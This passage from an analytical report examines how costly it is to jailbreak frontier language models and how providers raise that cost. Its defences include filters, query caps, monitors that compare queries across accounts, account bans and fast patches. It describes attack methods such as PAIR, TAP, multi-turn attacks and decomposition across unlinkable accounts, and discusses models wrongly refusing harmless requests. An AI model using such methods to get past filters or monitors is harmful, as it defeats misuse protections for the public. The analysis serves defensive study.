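With 1,000 failed candidates, the attacker should expect to try at least 333. At $10 per attempt, the lower bound on expected cost is about $3,300. This bound rises with the number of failed candidates and the price per attempt.

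FAR.AI's own figure is about $14,200 for each domain in which it found nothing. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. That claim is too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost and a single attacker could spend less. For example, if 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

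Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for an attacker who drops each candidate after 8 attempts as for one who always makes all 103, although by the formula the first should spend about a thirteenth as much. They also report it for every model, although the companies charge different prices. It is therefore safer to treat the figure as a rough sign that these models are much harder to jailbreak than Grok or Gemini, and not as a bound calculated for each model.

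The bound covers only attacks like the ones tested. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, at least one universal jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### What skilled attackers change

Expert choice of techniques made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. To find such an attack on Grok 4.5, an attacker would need to try one or two from the expert's list or about 16 chosen at random.

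Expert and random attacks tended to work best on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations. The expert mainly left out techniques that do nothing and used the effective ones more often, and didn't find new kinds of weakness. Neither the expert nor the random attacks produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

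A skilled attacker would also learn from refusals, but FAR.AI's test doesn't allow this. Timm and colleagues left out searches that adapt to the target because running them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They still expect such searches to do best against the most robust models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

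Other results suggest that adaptation matters a great deal. The coding agent in *RedDarwin* jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request it tried. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk from the GPT-5 period, Davies reports that a specialist team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it had tested, although better safeguards had made the work much harder. The dollar cost of API queries doesn't include the time that such work takes.

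### Two results on Fable 5

Franco counted 620 successful jailbreaks on Fable 5 across the four kinds of attack, while FAR.AI found none. The two studies mostly tested different domains. Franco's tree search did best on child safety (10.2%), hate speech and other social harms (8.2%), and political and public information (7.3%). FAR.AI didn't test any of these, and Franco had no separate category for chemical or biological weapons.

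The studies overlap most clearly on cyberattacks, and their results there agree. Franco's tree search succeeded on 4 of roughly 730 cyber requests on Fable 5, and the persuasion attack succeeded on none. On Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of the same requests.

They also defined success differently. Franco's searches generated new prompts for each request, and one harmful answer counted as a success. FAR.AI required one unchanging attack to work on three quarters of the requests in a domain. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in twenty when the prompt is tailored to it can easily have no universal jailbreak.

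Filters explain part of FAR.AI's result. When Timm and colleagues sent their requests to Fable 5 without any attack, the API blocked every one before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but few about chemistry or explosives, so the model itself must have refused nearly all of those. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate researchers. It also set the filters to block more borderline requests than on its earlier models.

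Neither study measured how many harmless requests the models refused. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces an index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. A model that refused everything would rank first on a measure of refusals alone.

Results also depend on when a model was tested. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it soon afterwards because of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the weakness had been dealt with by the time users regained access on July 1. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, so an attack that worked in June might not have worked in its tests.

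### One turn and several turns

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker can respond to each refusal. Working at Cisco, they tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks.

| Target model | Single turn | Several turns |
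|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

The first two models look almost equally safe on single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against the other. Part of each model's increase from single prompts to several turns comes from having more attempts, since every turn is another query.

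Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts on all three of Amazon's Nova models, with a 35-point difference on Nova Lite. A later turn can't undo an earlier success, so the single prompts and the conversations probably contained different attacks or requests. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. The multi-turn attacks also came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent.

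A model's settings can affect the attack success rate as much as the choice of model. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn attack success rate fell by 45 percentage points. They tested models without the system prompts and filters that finished products would add, so their rates may overstate the risk in those products.

### Breaks within one attempt in late 2026

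The most recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks through public contests and uses them to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt, either a single prompt or a conversation, gets past a model's safeguards.

| Target model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
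| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for one attempt per request. If each chemical request were tried ten times independently, at least one attempt would succeed for up to 13% of requests with GPT-6.2 Astra and up to 44% with Gemini 4 Neon. The actual shares would be lower because some requests are harder than others.

Rankings can change quickly or differ between testers. The security company F5 ranks Claude Sonnet 5 first, Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh in its undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Grok 4.5 was the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested in July. Grok's safeguards may have improved since then, but F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so its ranks aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's costs.

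Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 shows how much depends on the attacker. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. If everyone had the same 2.8% chance with each message, a person who sent 100 would almost certainly succeed at least once. Some of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages, but the average participant sent more than 1,200.

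## What raises the cost of a search

A search is easy when each reply helps the searcher choose the next prompt and the provider doesn't limit the number of prompts. To make it harder, providers can make replies less informative, block more of them, limit how many queries a user sends, link queries from the same user, close accounts, and patch a weakness before many people exploit it. All of these measures also affect people who aren't attacking anything.

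### Replies that give less away

The simplest defense is to hide the model's reasoning and token probabilities, since Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who see less need more queries. However, users can then no longer read the reasoning to check an answer.

Refusals also give searches such as PAIR useful feedback. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ProAct, which replaces refusals with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak. One model checks whether the target has refused. If so, a second writes a fake answer from a short summary of the request, and a third returns it for revision until it looks convincing. The search stops if its own judge accepts the fake.

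The table gives average success rates on Qwen2.5-7B across four sets of harmful requests. DAGR searches with single prompts, while X-Teaming attacks over several turns.

| Attack | No defence | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 71.5% | 1.0% |
| TAP | 80.5% | 5.8% |
| DAGR | 93.8% | 30.8% |
| X-Teaming | 98.3% | 63.3% |

ProAct helped least against the strongest attack. It acts only after a refusal, so it can't stop a prompt that the model answers straight away. The success rates are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues say they took them from the attack programs' own reports, where a convincing fake response would normally count as a success.

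A test of how well models follow instructions found no loss of quality with ProAct. But models rarely refuse the harmless instructions in such a test, so ProAct would hardly ever have acted. The people most likely to suffer are those whose legitimate questions the model would wrongly refuse. For example, a pharmacist asking about a dangerous dose would get a plausible fake answer instead of a refusal.

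Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that users objected to Claude Fable 5 silently passing some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that users would see every such switch and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. That safeguard wasn't aimed at jailbreaks, but jailbreak filters raise the same conflict, because an explanation that helps an honest user also gives feedback to someone searching for a jailbreak.

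### Filters and caps

A filter lowers the chance that a query succeeds, and filters now block far fewer harmless requests than they used to. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 additional refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor with two stages. The first checks all traffic using little compute and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of queries and added 3.5% to the compute used. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got all eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At 10 million queries a day, a 0.05% rate would mean 5,000 refusals a day, though some of those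 would be justified.

Filters can check the request, the reply or both. Zhao and colleagues tested a request filter and a reply filter separately on GPT-4.1 mini, against DAGR and X-Teaming. The attacks' average success rate was 89% with no filter, 61% with the request filter and 30% with the reply filter. The reply filter used three extra model agents, and a filter that waits for the whole reply delays it.

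A cap on attempts sets the query budget directly. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that it works best on models that are already hard to jailbreak, because jailbreaks for most requests succeed on less resistant models within ten queries.

A cap on all queries would also stop ordinary users from rephrasing a question, so it makes more sense to count only flagged queries. Whether ordinary users could tolerate this depends on how often the filter flags harmless queries. Suppose a provider suspends anyone who gets three flags in a month, and a busy user sends 1,000 harmless queries in that month. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them at random, the user has a 1.4% chance of being suspended. If it wrongly flags 0.38%, the chance rises to 73%. Real errors cluster on people who work in fields such as biology and security, so their chance of suspension would be higher than the average suggests.

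### Monitoring across queries

A search tends to send many similar prompts, and a monitor that stores earlier queries can detect this pattern. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a neural network that was trained to recognise sequences of similar queries and easily detected the leading attacks of the time.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a simple detector that stores a user's last *k* queries and measures how far each new query is from them. If the average distance falls below a threshold, the detector flags the user. For example, if a new query is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25 away from three stored queries, the average distance is 0.15, so a detector with a threshold of 0.2 would flag the user.

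Similarity between requests is a poor sign of an attack on a chatbot by itself, since someone polishing a job application also sends many versions of the same text. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) therefore also consider how suspicious the requests are. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion, and the system then groups it with similar requests from all users. If the request looks suspicious, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

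Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to detect cyberattacks spread over many accounts. They hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and compared the monitor with one that checks a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
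| 10 | Across conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests, so some caught attacks may already have done harm. Among 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, an error rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrong refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations. In real traffic, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The monitor also has to store and compare the prompts of people who have done nothing wrong.

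The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers sent it more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. They reused variants of the same jailbreak, so the monitor flagged them more often as related prompts built up in other sessions. Extra text within a single conversation helped the monitor only up to a point.

Monitoring across queries doesn't catch every attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested an earlier monitor of this kind and found that it reduced misuse but missed many attacks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when attackers can retry, a monitor that rarely blocks harmless requests gives little protection unless the provider can link identities reliably or make new ones costly.

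The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated search got past leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took about 660,000 queries ($330) for Anthropic and about 800,000 queries ($210) for OpenAI. It set off so many flags that the paper recommends that defenders monitor across queries.

### Closing accounts

Account closures make a search slower or more expensive only if replacing an account takes time or money. Suppose a query costs 1 cent, the filter flags half of a searcher's queries, and the provider closes an account after 20 flags. The searcher then loses an account every 40 queries. If a new account costs $10, the cost per query rises from 1 cent to 26 cents.

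There is little public evidence of how much account closures slow real searches, but there are figures on how many accounts are closed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. About 398,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine appeals.

Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as signing up from an unsupported country, so the total is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The number of mistaken bans is unknown. Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of all bans, but fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and some of the others may have had valid grounds to appeal.

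### Fast patches

A quick patch shortens how long a successful prompt stays useful. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a provider could patch after seeing one example of each of six types of jailbreak, including PAIR. For each type, a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then used these prompts, along with harmless ones, to retrain the filter that checks incoming requests.

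The patch cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the filter had not seen by a factor of more than 15. A 15-fold reduction may not be enough against repeated attempts. If an attack's success rate per attempt falls from 45% to 3%, there is still a 78% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds.

Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. But Peng and colleagues measured this on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that already excluded inappropriate content, and they also trained the filter on that collection. Harmless questions on sensitive topics would be a harder test.

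The method also assumes that the provider can recognise successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. If the provider finds several at once, it has to decide which to fix first. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a draft framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that updates while a search is still running. A small model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the target, to make any harmful intent plain. When the target refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to get firmer refusals for similar prompts. What the searcher learned from earlier replies may then no longer apply.

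The table gives success rates on Llama 3 70B, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Attack | No defence | Rewriting only | Rewriting with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP | 91% | 45% | 32% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 51% | 33% |

Updating the rewriter during the attacks lowered the attacks' success rate by a further 13 to 30 percentage points. Answers to harmless prompts improved slightly, as measured by how well the target predicted a reference answer. However, the test had only about two harmless prompts for every harmful one. In real traffic nearly all prompts are harmless, so wrong refusals would make up more of what the rewriter learns from, which might lead it to cause more of them. The updates also take extra computation, which Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for live services.

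### From search effort to yearly risk

Making a search harder reduces harm only if it makes some attackers give up or fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate how many would. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper's example is about an imaginary developer whose model could help people with little expertise cause large-scale harm.

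The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long each tester takes to get past the safeguards. Banning the testers would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace an account when the provider checks identities.

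The next step is to compare that time with how long attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The average runs over the different amounts of time that people are willing to spend.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* answers a day. With an unprotected model, this takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of jailbreaking, but the answers are just as useful once the attacker has them, so

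*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model at all. (The published formula for the risk with no model contains a slip. It uses the success curve for the unprotected model, which would mean that a protected model could never add risk.)

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that requires 60 answers, and they can use two answers a day. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Of the 100, 50 would spend at least 30 days on the attack, 20 at least 60 days, 5 at least 120 days and 1 at least 240 days. Without AI, the project takes 240 days.

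| Situation | Days needed | People who finish | Successes per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 240 | 1 | 0.1 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50 | 5 | $490 million |
| Half a day of jailbreaking per answer | 60 | 20 | 2 | $190 million |
| The same, with a ban after every 4 answers that costs 4 days | 120 | 5 | 0.5 | $40 million |
| Shared universal jailbreak that sets off no flags | 30 | 50 | 5 | $490 million |

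If the threshold is $50 million a year, only jailbreaking time and bans together meet it. The 15 bans add 60 days, twice as long as the jailbreaking itself.

Making a search take many times longer can still have almost no effect. If the time per answer rises from one minute to ten, the search adds only nine more hours to a 30-day project, and few people would give up because of that. The benefit of slowing the search also has an upper limit, because once the project takes 240 days with the model, attackers do just as well without it.

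### When one jailbreak is shared

The last row of the table shows how a single success can cancel the whole gain. Finding a universal jailbreak may take months, but once somebody publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no searching. A search that costs $14,000, about the minimum Timm and colleagues estimated for the best-defended models, comes to $14 per person if 1,000 people use the result.

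The developer's best protection is then to patch the jailbreak quickly. At two answers a day, an attacker who relies on the shared jailbreak gets 2 of the 60 answers if the patch takes a day, 14 if it takes a week, and all 60 if it takes a month. Attackers who already have 30 answers need only 15 days to get the rest.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the model and its filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks caught by its filters, posted online or bought through a bounty. If these updates fail, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for the 30-day project above, so the conclusion depends heavily on the length of the attack.

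The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled, so would the risk. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that it is hard to apply to harms that take only a few requests. An attacker who needs just two answers could get both from a shared jailbreak before even a daily patch arrived.
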